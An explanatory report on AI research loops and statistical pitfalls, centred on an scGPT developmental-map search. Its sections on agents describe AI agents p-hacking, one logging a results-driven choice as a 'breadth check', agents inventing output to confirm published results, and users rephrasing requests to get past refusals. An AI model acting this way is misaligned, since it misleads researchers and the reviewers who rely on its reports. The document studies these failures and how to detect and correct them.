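H65's map was trained on the same developmental tree that the gates score it against, so the evidence has to come from the holdouts, which test different things. In the random and donor holdouts, the map has usually been trained on the same cell types from other people or tissues. The target distance between two anchors depends only on their cell types, so the map can succeed by recognising a monocyte and reproducing the distances it learned for monocytes. These holdouts show that the map works on new samples of cell types it has already seen.

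The clade holdout is a better test of development because it uses lineages the map was not trained on. H65 passed it on both the internal panel and the larger one, so the map had not simply memorised the tree. Similarity between cell types could still explain much of this result. A B cell's gene activity is closer to a T cell's than to a red blood cell's, so a map that places similar cells together would put B cells in roughly the right place even if it had never trained on B cells.

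Training on the tree also affects comparisons with other methods. In the scGPT paper's benchmark, the map trained on individual cells had an average correlation of 0.249 with developmental order, while raw gene activity had −0.044. Only the map was trained on developmental distances, so the benchmark can't show how much of its advantage came from scGPT and how much from that training.

Another comparison used small neural networks trained directly on each classification task from the raw activity of 1,200 genes. The better network beat the scGPT-based method at identifying developmental stages, with an average accuracy across stages of 0.504 against 0.468. The scGPT-based method was better at separating two kinds of T cell, with an AUROC of 0.856 against 0.827. This suggests that the scGPT-based features help with some tasks, but these networks had not trained on the tree either.

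### The missing control: an untrained model

The direct way to measure scGPT's contribution is to repeat the whole procedure with an untrained version. A program can replace the model's weights with random numbers, fit the same map to the same tree and apply the same gates. The scGPT paper reports neither this control nor one with random matrices in place of the attention weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why such a control is necessary. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis without correction for multiple tests found brain areas that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. Similarly, a small classifier reading the activations of a language model with random weights could predict, to some extent, whether film reviews were positive or negative.

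A random network can pass such tests because its activations still carry information about its input. If positive reviews use different words from negative ones, the network's activations will differ too, and a classifier, called a probe, can learn the difference. H65's map is also a probe. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites work by Hewitt and Liang showing that a probe's accuracy reflects both what the model represents and what the probe can learn by itself.

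The problem is especially clear for H65. The attention-drift features come from multiplying the activity of 1,200 genes by scGPT's matrices, and the trained map then multiplies the result by another matrix. These two multiplications are equivalent to multiplying by a single combined matrix, so a map trained directly on the 1,200 genes could in principle produce the same output. scGPT's matrices can still help by steering the training towards a map that works on new cells, which matters with only 298 anchors. Training the same kind of map on raw gene activity, and on features made with random matrices in place of scGPT's, then comparing the scores would measure that help.

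Other studies suggest that the raw data would do well. *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (Souza and Mehta, 2026) matched or nearly matched the best results on several standard tests using careful normalisation and linear methods. In *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, a standard summary of the 2,000 most variable genes was often better than cell models at putting cells in developmental order. The models did have an advantage when researchers supplied only one labelled cell per type, so their training had some value.

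Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to put such comparisons on one scale. The floor is the score that simple inputs can reach, and the ceiling is the score that the full input allows. The model's share of the room between them is:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, a score of 0.6 with a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9 gives a share of 25%. The same score with a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.7 gives 83%. Garg applied this to scGPT and found that it only partially captures real variation in a gene's activity between cells beyond what sequencing depth predicts.

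The ceiling also matters when a result fails on new data. In one of Garg's tests on small artificial models, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, but the models' share of the available room stayed at about 80%. The score fell because the new data contained less information. H65's failure on unseen lineages in the lung panel could partly have the same cause, but nobody can tell without a floor and a ceiling for that panel.

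One result in the scGPT paper hints at what a random control might show. Kendiukhov screened all 96 attention heads and refitted the map to each of the best five. These five came from three different layers, yet their adjusted correlations were all between 0.610 and 0.636. The paper takes the success of a single head as a sign that the developmental signal is concentrated there. But many different heads would also score about the same if most of the signal were already in the gene activity. Because the five were the best of 96, their scores don't show how badly a poor head would do.

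Researchers have run the untrained control on much larger models. *C3P* (2026), a study of bacterial gene regulation, compared several trained DNA models, including Evo 2, with randomly initialised versions. Evo 2 is the model in which Goodfire found a representation of the tree of life. The control would take little compute for H65, since preparing the features and training the map took about 100 seconds.

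## What many attempts do to the evidence

If a loop tests enough false hypotheses, one will pass even a strict gate by luck, and the report of the search usually focuses on the hypotheses that passed.

### How often luck passes a gate

Suppose a loop tests 65 hypotheses, all of them false, and each has a 0.001 chance of passing a permutation gate. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

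1 − 0.999⁶⁵ ≈ 6.3%

If the loop tries six variants of each hypothesis, with different features or fitting methods, it runs 390 tests:

1 − 0.999³⁹⁰ ≈ 32%

A threshold that looks strict for one test therefore gives a nearly one-in-three chance of a false discovery over the whole search. Outsiders can't do this calculation for the scGPT search because the paper doesn't give the number of tests.

A Bonferroni correction for 390 tests would lower a threshold of 0.05 to about 0.00013. H65's p-value of 0.0005 would fail, but so would any other result, because about 2,000 shuffles cannot produce a lower p-value. With that many shuffles, no result can pass a correction for more than 100 tests. A loop that expects to run 390 tests needs at least 7,799 shuffles per test.

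Luck is still an unlikely explanation for H65, because H65 also passed on the larger panel of 616 anchors, and a chance pattern in one set of cells would probably not recur in another. The second panel is not fully independent, though. Kendiukhov excluded the cells in the internal panel but does not mention excluding their donors, so some people may have contributed to both. Passing on both panels also does not rule out a confound, since a confound would recur too.

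### Why branches are not independent

The calculation above assumes that the tests are independent. In a real search, the branches share data, a model and most of their code, which changes the result in three ways.

Variants of one hypothesis tend to pass or fail together, which lowers the chance of at least one lucky pass. If the six variants of each hypothesis always agreed, the 390 tests would count as 65 and that chance would fall back to 6.3%. If all 390 tests always agreed, it would be 0.1%.

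A shared confound can instead push many branches over the threshold at once, as may have happened with bridge curvature in the 141-hypothesis screen. The formula puts no limit on how often a confound does this.

The executor also chooses each test after seeing earlier results. Suppose a false hypothesis reaches a p-value of 0.01 by luck, and the executor tries a variant because the result looked promising. If the two scores roughly follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9, the variant has about a 1.1% chance of passing at 0.001, compared with 0.1% for a new false hypothesis. Following up near misses is sensible research practice, but a variant tested on the same data can benefit from the same luck as the original.

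### Reusing a holdout

A holdout protects against this only while its scores do not influence the search. H38, the scGPT hypothesis about communication between cells, shows how a holdout can gradually lose its value even if nobody trains on it.

H38 beat its baseline, a two-dimensional principal component analysis (PCA), by 0.054 on its internal panel of 104 anchors, but lost to it on an external panel of 102. Kendiukhov then developed a series of new versions and scored them on external data. The supplement leaves out versions 6 and 8.

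| Version | Main change | External correlation | Margin over PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | none | 0.909 | −0.0736 |
| 4 | Cleaner gene pairs, harder counterexamples | 0.885 | −0.0909 |
| 5 | Training on individual cells | 0.962 | −0.0199 |
| 7 | New training objective, several maps combined | 0.971 | −0.0061 |
| 9 | New objective applied to individual cells | 0.980 | +0.0032 |
| 10 | Additional map types | 0.975 | −0.0021 |
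| 11 | 100,000 cells from more varied tissues | 0.983 | +0.0057 |

In defence, Kendiukhov says that the external evaluation stayed frozen and that no version used information from the external data. This is true of the training, but the scores are also information about the external panel. If version 4 had won by a wide margin, there would probably have been no version 11. Anyone who uses a score to decide what to change, which version to keep or when to stop is fitting the search to the holdout.

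Chance alone could produce a margin as large as version 11's. If eight versions were all exactly as good as the baseline, and chance made their measured margins vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.004, the best of the eight would have an average margin of +0.0057, the same as version 11. Kendiukhov doesn't report the uncertainty in the measured margins, so the real standard deviation could be larger or smaller than 0.004.

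Selection is a poor explanation for the whole improvement, because most of the rise in correlation, from 0.885 to about 0.98, came in one step, when version 5 switched to individual cells. But selection could easily explain why the final margin is just above zero instead of just below it. Version 11 included three maps, with margins of −0.0906, +0.0008 and +0.0057, and the headline result is the best of them. The evidence supports the claim that the later versions roughly match a two-dimensional PCA on this panel, but not that they beat it. In a separate classification test, a six-dimensional PCA did better than H38's two-dimensional map.

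The larger panel used for H65 had a similar problem. Kendiukhov trained "hybrid" maps with four settings in each of two sweeps and chose one map per sweep using a formula calculated on that panel. The paper then compares the chosen hybrid with other maps on the same panel, so some of the hybrid's small advantage over the map trained on individual cells may come from having been selected on that panel.

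Dwork and colleagues studied this problem in 2015 under the name "adaptive data analysis". Their approach relies on stability, meaning that changing one observation should have little effect on the search's result. A simpler remedy is to score the finished method once on new data. Kendiukhov did something close to this for H65 with the panel of 165 anchors, where the finished map had a correlation of 0.500, but reports no such test for version 11 of H38.

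### Agents asked for a compelling finding

An agent can make the same kind of selection within a single analysis. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured how often this produces false findings. They simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of a job-support programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured after 6 and 12 months.

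The agent was prompted for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. It was encouraged to explore different outcomes and groups of participants, and to discuss the exploratory nature of the result. An agent that chose its analysis without looking at the results would report a p-value of 0.05 or lower about 5% of the time.

| Model | Reports with p ≤ 0.05 | Tests the agent said it ran (median) | Significant reports that corrected for multiple tests | Significant reports with the corrected p-value in the opening |
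|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 378 | 96% | 10% |

The rates of false findings, which run from 54% to 98%, are less surprising given the request. Nine outcomes at two times make 18 tests, and if these were independent, at least one would be significant in 60% of datasets. Subgroups add many more tests. The agents also disclosed a lot. Most of the significant reports from the two Claude models said near the start that the finding failed, for example because it was consistent with chance. But the single p-value each agent returned as its answer was never the corrected one, so a loop that reads only that number would treat the finding as real.

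The individual analyses were mostly sound. In a related experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that GPT-6-Luna had written and ran them on new datasets that contained no effects. The programs gave false positives 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the expected 5%. The error came from using the same data to choose the analysis and to test it.

Reviewers can have a hard time catching analyses that were chosen for their p-values. In one experiment, GPT-6-Luna analysed thousands of samples from a well-known study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs. It chose a given measure of employment at least twice as often when that measure gave the lowest p-value, and the reported p-values bunched just below 0.05. Yet GPT-6.1-Sol, acting as a reviewer, judged 98.5% of the analyses methodologically sound. The reviewer had the final code and the stated hypothesis, but not the p-values or the history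 of the search. A reviewer in a research loop would need that history, because an analysis can be defensible on its own even if it was chosen for its result.

### Why counting the tests is not enough

A Bonferroni correction for the number of tests can be too small, because an agent's count can leave out choices that matter. Suppose an agent plots all thirty leaf traits in the bean example against yield and then tests only the most promising one. It has run one test, but its p-value is about as misleading as the lowest p-value from thirty tests.

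The minimum-wage experiment shows how unstable the count of analyses can be. GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and reported a p-value of 0.027, which a Holm correction (a refinement of Bonferroni) raised to 0.70. When the team reran the agent on random parts of the data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. Across these runs it settled on 129 different analyses, many of which were not among the original 26.

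The correct list would include every analysis the agent might have reported if the data had been different. Correcting for all 129 would eliminate almost any finding, even though the agent had some preference for its chosen analysis regardless of the results. It is more useful to ask how much the result influenced the agent's choice.

### Correcting a p-value for selection

Gunsilius and colleagues answer this question with Bayes' rule. Take one analysis and suppose there is no real effect. They want to know how often its p-value will be at or below some number t in the cases where the agent selects that analysis. Bayes' rule gives:

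P(p ≤ t | selected) = P(p ≤ t) × P(selected | p ≤ t) / P(selected)

When there is no effect, a valid p-value is at or below t with probability t. The first term on the right is therefore just t. The remaining fraction is the selection multiplier, λ:

λ(t) = P(selected | p ≤ t) / P(selected)

So the chance of a p-value of t or lower, given selection, is t × λ(t). Setting t to the p-value that the agent reported gives the corrected p-value:

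corrected p = p × λ(p)

Suppose an agent reports that leaf width affects yield, with a p-value of 0.03. If the agent would choose leaf width in 10% of all datasets but in 24.2% of those where the p-value is 0.03 or lower, the multiplier is 24.2 / 10, or 2.42. The corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2.42, or about 0.073, which is no longer below 0.05.

If the results don't influence which analysis the agent reports, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value stays the same. If the agent always reports the lowest of thirty independent p-values, the multiplier is close to 30 for small p-values, which nearly matches the Bonferroni correction. If the agent would report the analysis only when its p-value was at least as low as the one it found, the corrected p-value is 1 and the result provides no evidence.

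### Replaying the agent

Nobody can read the selection probabilities from a language model's weights, but an agent can repeat its work from the same starting point without remembering the first attempt. This makes it possible to estimate them:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and saves a program that runs only its chosen analysis.
2. A script draws random subsamples of the data and runs the saved program on each one. It sorts them into a favourable group, where the p-value is at or below the original one, and an unfavourable group, where it is higher.
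3. Fresh copies of the agent receive subsamples from both groups, with the original prompt, and choose their own analyses.
4. Each copy states its statistical model and hypothesis. Only then does it see the original agent's description and judge whether the two match.
5. The script calculates the share of matches in each group.

If a is the share of matches in the favourable group and b the share in the unfavourable group, then:

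corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The subsamples contain no repeated participants, because an agent might notice duplicates and behave differently. In early trials, agents noticed when the sample size in the documentation did not match the data, so the team changed the documentation for each replay.

The team applied the procedure to survey data from 46 countries on immigration and support for the welfare state. The prompt was written as if from a pro-immigration think tank that wanted to lead with its most compelling finding. GPT-6-Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes and chose support for the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate". It wrote in its log that the other regressions were a "breadth check" and that the results had not driven its decision.

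The replays contradict this. The agent chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%). The multiplier was again 2.42, but the original p-value, 0.0123, was lower than in the bean example, so the corrected value was about 0.030. The finding stayed significant after the team allowed for the limited number of replays.

### How well the correction works

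Gunsilius and colleagues first checked the method on selection rules they knew. In one test, GPT-6-Luna had to report a named analysis if its result was negative and significant, and otherwise the most negative alternative. The replays raised the p-value from 0.026 to 0.366, close to the 0.350 obtained by applying the rule exactly to 20,000 subsamples.

In the simulated job-support trial, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, using 640 replays per dataset. The team then used data from three published studies, but shuffled the treatment labels or invented a treatment so that no effect was possible. On that data, the rate fell from 97.1% to 5.9%, using 240 replays per dataset.

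The corrected test also misses more real effects than a test chosen in advance. When the programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the test chosen in advance detected the effect in 79% of datasets and the corrected test in 49.5%. For an effect of 9.6 points, the rates were 99% and 88%. Choosing the test beforehand is therefore much better if the researcher already knows what to test, and the correction is for cases where exploration was the purpose.

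It depends on several assumptions:

- The prompt does not change in response to the data. If a person looks at a result and asks for another attempt, the replays do not include that person's choice.
- The p-value would have been valid if someone had chosen the analysis in advance. The correction does nothing about confounds such as soil in the bean example.
- The agent describes its analysis accurately and recognises a match.
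- The results influence the agent's choice on the full data about as much as they do on the smaller subsamples. More replays can't fix a mismatch.
- The agent selects the same analysis reasonably often. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials, none of the first replays or the additional ones matched the original, so there was no estimate and the method counted the result as not significant.
- The data consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries. The method does not cover time series or maps in which neighbouring points affect one another.

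Replays also take a lot of computing time. The three published studies used 24,440 replays in total, and in some experiments an agent spent up to 157,000 times as long choosing an analysis as its program took to run. Replaying an eight-hour loop 240 times would take 80 days if the replays ran one after another, though they could run in parallel.

In principle, the replayed "agent" could be an entire loop, with its executor, reviewer and gates, because the method requires only the final choice. But the method would suit the scGPT search badly. Cells from one donor are not independent, so it would have to subsample donors rather than cells, and even the larger panel has only 21 donors, so a 10% subsample would contain two. A broad search might also rarely arrive at the same hypothesis twice. For such loops, a preregistered test of each surviving hypothesis on new data is simpler.

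### When agents resist

Some agents refuse to search for significance. The prompt in the minimum-wage experiment asked for the most statistically compelling finding the agent could justify. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to choose a finding on that basis in 97% of replays. When working with the full data, it explained that choosing the lowest p-value "from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Its selection multiplier was 1.00, compared with 1.72 for GPT-6-Luna and 1.98 for GPT-6.1-Sol.

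Claude sometimes recognised the famous study, which might have made it more careful, but the multiplier was still only 1.01 when the team disguised the data. The same model reported a significant finding in 74 of the 100 simulated trials that contained no effect. Its restraint therefore depended on the task, and good behaviour in one run does not show that an agent will behave well in the next project.

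Newer agents also seem to resist some kinds of pressure better than older ones. Miao and colleagues reported in 2026 that agents told to hold pro- or anti-immigration views tended to produce results that matched those views. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 22 of the 37 analyses that passed a review of their methods were significant in the direction of the assigned view. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none were. But GPT-6-Luna selected significant results almost every time in the simulated trials, so resistance to one kind of pressure does not imply resistance to another.

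Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found a similar split on the same immigration question. Claude Code and Codex each analysed the data 20 times. Telling them that the researcher held anti-immigration views changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. An explicit instruction to look for support for the hypothesis raised the share of runs in which Claude Code declared it supported from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. The increase came mostly from Claude Code leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion.

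A loop can prevent this failure by having a script apply the gate, so that the agent doesn't write the conclusion. The agent can still try different analyses until one passes.

Pressure can also lead agents to fabricate results. The 2026 study *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tested whether Claude Code and Codex could rerun published studies from the supplied code. In some cases, both agents had correctly concluded that they could not complete the analysis, but when the prompt pushed them to confirm the published result, they filled the gaps with invented output based on numbers from the paper.

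*Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026) examined whether coding agents refuse requests to p-hack, which means trying or adjusting analyses until one gives a significant result. According to *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026), that study found that the agents refuse such requests, but users can get around the refusal by rephrasing the request as a search for legitimate reasons.

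Daley and colleagues saw this happen at Meta, where an agent helps staff analyse product experiments. One user asked whether there were valid reasons to remove a date whose removal would make the result significant. Another asked for any seven-day period with a significant effect. These requests sometimes succeeded, and in some sessions the agent recommended dropping unfavourable days. The arithmetic in the agent's reports was reliable because ordinary code calculated every number, but the choice of days was sometimes unreliable.

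An analyst's time used to limit how many comparisons a team could make, but an agent can run another in seconds. Meta now audits finished sessions for searches across measures or time periods, and for data exclusions or experiment extensions made because of the results. These audits can catch an open request for a significant result. They may miss a case like GPT-6-Luna's immigration analysis, where the search was logged as a breadth check and only the replays showed that the results had influenced the choice.

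## The handover from the loop to human researchers

Many loops stop once a result has passed the gates, and people take over the design, analysis and interpretation. Lu and colleagues expect The AI Scientist to work this way in the near term, screening ideas so that researchers can concentrate on the promising ones. They also describe a human study that had nearly the same core idea as one of the system's proposals and carried it out better.

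### What should cross the handover

Suppose the seed company's loop ends with one surviving claim: thick leaves go with high yield, with a p-value of 0.004. A researcher who receives only that sentence must either accept it or start again. To judge the claim, the researcher needs its exact wording, the plants it covers and the gates it passed. The researcher also needs the history of attempts, because 0.004 is weak evidence if it is the best of thirty results. The record of failed branches shows which explanations the loop has already tested, and may include a true effect that failed a gate by chance. The code shows what the loop actually measured. Finally, the researcher needs new plants to test the claim on, because the loop derived it from the original 40.

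*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard package for most of this, called an Agent-Native Research Artifact. It has separate folders for the claims and reasoning, the code and settings, the raw results, and a branching record of everything the project tried, including why each dead end failed. Labels on the entries distinguish what the user did from what an AI suggested or carried out.

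The 23 machine-learning papers the team checked fully specified only 45.4% of the 8,921 details needed to reproduce them. Agents that worked from the new packages answered 93.7% of questions about a project correctly, compared with 72.4% for agents that had the usual paper and code. The packages raised agents' success at reproducing the work by less, from 57.4% to 64.4%. The tests used only agents as readers, so a human researcher might benefit more or less.

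*XScientist* (Jixiang Luo, 2026) describes a similar system in which agents can add to the research record but not overwrite it. A correction becomes a new entry linked to the old one, and failed attempts and blocked gates stay in the history. The record also distinguishes between review by the system's own model, review by an outside AI, and approval by a qualified person. It can't recover a failure that nobody recorded, though, and the operator could still alter the underlying files.

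A person who takes over from a large loop may not have time to read all this. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) presents a tool that uses the papers, reviews and scores in a large collection of AI-written papers to direct people to the most important or suspicious results. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah found that AI auditors did little better than chance when they had only the paper. People who rely on such summaries may have the same trouble.

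Rerunning the code is a useful first check. Wehr and colleagues inspected the analysis programs from their automated psychology studies, reran them on their own computers and got the same values as in the manuscripts. This rules out invented numbers but not mistakes in the method.

No package can supply unused data. Somebody has to set it aside before the loop starts or collect it afterwards.

### The author-led phase of the scGPT search

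After H65 passed the gates, Kendiukhov tested the map of blood development on other cells, including the larger panel of 616 anchors averaged from 564,253 cells. Kendiukhov then turned the map into a program that runs without the rest of scGPT and compared it with established methods. The tasks included estimating pseudotime (a number that places each cell along the path from stem cell to mature cell), identifying a cell's lineage or stage, and separating similar cells such as monocytes and macrophages.

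The version of the map trained on individual cells was best at pseudotime but had mixed results elsewhere. Across nine measures, it significantly beat the strongest alternative on four, lost to it on four, and showed no clear difference on the ninth. It also beat a small neural network trained on scGPT's ordinary embeddings on six of eight classification measures. In that comparison, the map took about three and a half minutes and the network took about two hours, mostly because the network required running all the cells through scGPT first.

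Kendiukhov then made the program smaller:

| Version | Size | Measures with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three matrices, averaged from many attention heads | 17.5 MB | reference |
| One attention head | 5.9 MB | 0 of 8 |
| Simplified to 64 components | 0.73 MB | 5 of 8 |
| 16 components with 60 input and 60 output genes each | 0.12 MB | 7 of 8 |

The comparison found no significant loss from using one attention head instead of the full version. It used 12 splits of the data, which may be too few to detect a small loss, so the result does not show that the two work equally well.

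To interpret the 64-component version, Kendiukhov removed one component at a time and measured how much the classifications worsened. Four components accounted for 66.2% of the total decline. Their genes matched recognisable groups of blood cells. One component, for example, separated B cells from T cells and natural killer cells. But when the program used only these four components, its accuracy at identifying lineages fell from 0.820 to 0.572.

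Another test moved stem-cell anchors through the map towards other cell types. The shift towards the myeloid lineage, which includes monocytes and granulocytes, worked as expected, but an attempt to turn one kind of T cell into another did not. Both changed only numbers in the map, not real cells.

### Who ran the follow-up tests

According to the main text, the author designed, analysed and interpreted this whole phase, including the "closure tests" that checked H65 more thoroughly and the transfer to the larger panel. The supplement instead lists these tests and the transfer as the third stage of the autonomous loop.

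Who ran these tests affects how much credit the loop deserves. If the agents did, they found a candidate and also produced much of the evidence that it holds on other cells. If Kendiukhov did, the loop narrowed dozens of ideas to one, which is a useful but much smaller contribution.

The handover also affects how independent the evidence is. An executor that misunderstood the table of developmental distances during the search could make the same mistake in the external test, and its reviewer could miss it again. A person starting from the raw data might notice it. But Kendiukhov had built the loop and kept its gates for the manual phase, so was not an outside replicator.

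Both accounts could be partly true if Kendiukhov chose the tests and the agents ran them. Labels like those in Liu, Pei and colleagues' packages would settle the question, and the iteration logs might too.

### Selection after the handover

People can also choose what to report after seeing the results. Kendiukhov gives enough detail to show several places where such choices could have made the map look better.

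The abstract leads with a correlation of 0.439 between the map's pseudotime and the known order of development. This is an average of absolute values, so a backwards order counts the same as a forwards one. The average signed correlation, which the supplement names as the primary measure, was 0.249.

A method that scores +0.4 on one donor and −0.4 on another has a signed average of 0 and an absolute average of 0.4. So even a method that guesses the direction at random has a positive absolute average. The outside methods in the benchmark had signed averages between −0.10 and 0.00, but their absolute averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.33.

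Using the absolute correlation is defensible, because a biologist who knows where the stem cells are can reverse a backwards ordering. It reduces the map's lead over Palantir, a standard pseudotime method, from about 0.30 to 0.11. The abstract reports the absolute scores, but the p-values beside them seem to come from the signed scores, since the table of paired tests gives the difference from Palantir as 0.293. Those p-values can't show that the lead in absolute correlation is significant.

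Even 0.249 may overstate the map's lead over other methods, because it is an average over 352 donor results, while most other methods have only 307. The paired differences imply that the map averaged about 0.19 in the cases where most of those methods also produced a result, which is still well ahead of them.

The choice of measure matters for classification too. According to the abstract, the map was best at separating monocytes from macrophages, with an AUROC of 0.951. On balanced accuracy for the same task, a simple principal component analysis scored 0.871, higher than the map's 0.864.

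The p-values are also too small because the benchmark reuses donors. It has 88 test splits with four donors each, but these come from only 15 people, who appear about 23 times each on average. If each donor counted once, the paper's statistical test could not give a p-value below 2/2¹⁵, or about 0.00006, even if the map did better for all 15. The abstract gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ as the upper limit on the p-values for all its comparisons. Kendiukhov acknowledges the reuse as a limitation.

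Choosing the single attention head caused a different problem. Kendiukhov ranked all 96 heads by how well maps built from them worked on the larger panel, then reported the top head's correlation of 0.634 on that same panel. The panel had also been used to choose between hybrid maps and compare numbers of dimensions, so by then it was a development set. Testing the chosen head on the separate panel of 165 anchors would have given a fairer score, but the paper reports no such test.

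The benchmark may not fully hold out its test donors either. Each split excludes them from the classifiers' training data, but Kendiukhov trained the map only once, on cells from 23 donors in the same atlas, some of whom may be test donors. This probably made little difference, since H65 did about as well on new donors as on random anchors.

### What still stands

The test on the panel of 165 anchors avoids most of these problems. Kendiukhov trained the map and chose the number of dimensions on the internal panel, then froze every weight and applied the map to a separate set of seven donors. Nothing in the stated procedure depended on the new data. Adjusting for donor and tissue lowered the correlation only from 0.500 to 0.476, and the permutation test gave the lowest p-value it could.

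This is good evidence that the map carries over to new people, but the test is coarse. The panel covers only seven developmental stages, so its 13,530 pairs of anchors have at most 21 different target distances between stages.

The pseudotime ranking also held in the 40 splits on which Kendiukhov ran every method, and the map's signed average there was 0.236. Neither result shows how much scGPT itself contributed.

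### Checkpoints during the run

Kendiukhov describes one handover, which comes after the search. People can also step in during a run. In Xia and Wang's ResearchLoop, for instance, a person decides which files a claim requires and a program checks for them.

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes from a topic to a finished paper in 23 stages and lets users choose how often to intervene. The lightest option pauses at three fixed checkpoints: after the literature screening, after the experiment design, and at the final quality check. The team ran each of seven modes once on the same ten machine-learning topics. Each paper received a score from 1 to 10 and needed at least 5 to pass.

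| Mode | Where guidance arrives | Usable papers | Average score | Papers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | the three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| CoPilot | six points, before and after the experiments | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | all 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | three points before the experiments | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
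| Post-Experiment | three points after the experiments | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |

Liu, Qiu and colleagues conclude that help at a few important points works better than either no help or constant supervision. For example, on one topic the system had to compare ways of doing cross-validation, which estimates a model's accuracy by repeatedly holding out parts of the data. In Full-Auto mode, all eight methods had exactly zero bias. An automatic check flagged the identical results, but the run continued and produced a paper. The zeros also passed the check for invented numbers, because the program had recorded them.

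In CoPilot mode, the system had guidance to check that the methods gave different results, that the slowest one fitted the time limit, and that the logs supported every claim in the paper. The new experiment found differences between the methods. Asking for different results was sensible here because eight identical zeros almost certainly meant a bug. In a search for a real effect, telling an agent to make sure that the conditions differ could push it to find a difference that isn't there.

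The comparison between modes is weaker than it looks, mainly because no people took part. The "human" guidance was scripted, and in Step-by-Step mode it consisted mostly of approvals. The experiment can't show whether a researcher who examined every stage carefully would help or hinder the work. Step-by-Step also covered all six points at which CoPilot received guidance, supposedly with the same guidance, so its much lower score is puzzling. The team attributes the gap to noise from the extra approvals, but with one run per topic it could also be chance.

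Extra attempts can raise the average score without human guidance. When the team ran Full-Auto three times per topic and kept the best paper, the average was 5.62, higher than for Gate-Only or Step-by-Step, but only three papers passed.

AutoResearchClaw can also pause for human input when its estimated uncertainty is high, and it learns to pause less at stages where the user nearly always approves. This saves time, but if a user approves everything without reading it, the system will learn to stop pausing. It may also fail to pause for errors it makes when its estimated uncertainty is low.

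Checkpoints held after the results are known add another source of selection. If a person sees a disappointing result and suggests a different analysis, that suggestion becomes part of the search, so the history needs to include it.

### Handing a result to a laboratory

In biomedicine, the next step is often a physical experiment, which solves the problem of finding unused data by creating new data. *AutoScientists* (2026), which describes teams of agents for long computational searches, warns against treating the agents' outputs as biologically actionable without expert review and independent validation.

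Experiments are too slow and expensive to test every hypothesis that survives the loop. Zitnik and colleagues propose that scientists decide which experiments to pursue while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. This makes the quality of the loop's last filter very important. In the 141-hypothesis screen, about half of the results that had passed their main control failed the strictest audit. A laboratory that received the list before the audit would have spent about half its effort on hypotheses that a computer could have rejected.

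Google's Co-Scientist, which generates and ranks hypotheses, is an example of this handover. According to Jixiang Luo, experts selected five of its candidate compounds for laboratory tests against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Three reduced the survival of cancer cells in preliminary tests on four leukaemia cell lines and a control line.

This is evidence that the three compounds work, at least in a dish. It is weaker evidence about Co-Scientist, because the experts' choice was part of the process. To judge what the system added, we would need to know how many of five compounds chosen by the same experts without it would have worked. With only five tests, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

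Researchers need to check written claims before planning an experiment around them. Luo also cites an evaluation of Kosmos, another research system, in which experts judged 79.4% of 102 statements from three reports to be accurate. If errors were independent and an experiment relied on five such statements, the chance that all five were accurate would be about 32%.

The published work includes no laboratory test of H65. Biologists already know the tree it recovers, so an experiment would have to test something new, such as a prediction about which genes make a cell switch from one branch to another. Kendiukhov suggests using the map to choose such experiments.

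### Inheriting the loop's framing

A researcher who takes over a claim may also adopt the loop's assumptions about which questions to ask. The closest experimental evidence comes from agents. Liu, Pei and colleagues gave agents the record of an earlier run on five open-ended tasks. Knowing about past failures sped up the agents' progress, but it could also keep a capable agent from trying anything outside the earlier run's approach.

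The evidence about people is less direct. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, warns that handing deliberation over to AI could narrow research. It cites a study in which college admissions essays by GPT-4 were less novel as a group than essays by people. That study did not examine scientists inheriting hypotheses, and GPT-4 is an old model.

The scGPT search is consistent with this worry but can't confirm it. The manual phase kept the loop's gates and focused mostly on how accurate, small and interpretable the map could become. It also compared the map with networks trained on raw gene activity, which partly tests whether scGPT is needed, but neither phase included the untrained-model control. However, Kendiukhov set up the search, so the framing may have passed from the person to the loop rather than the other way round.

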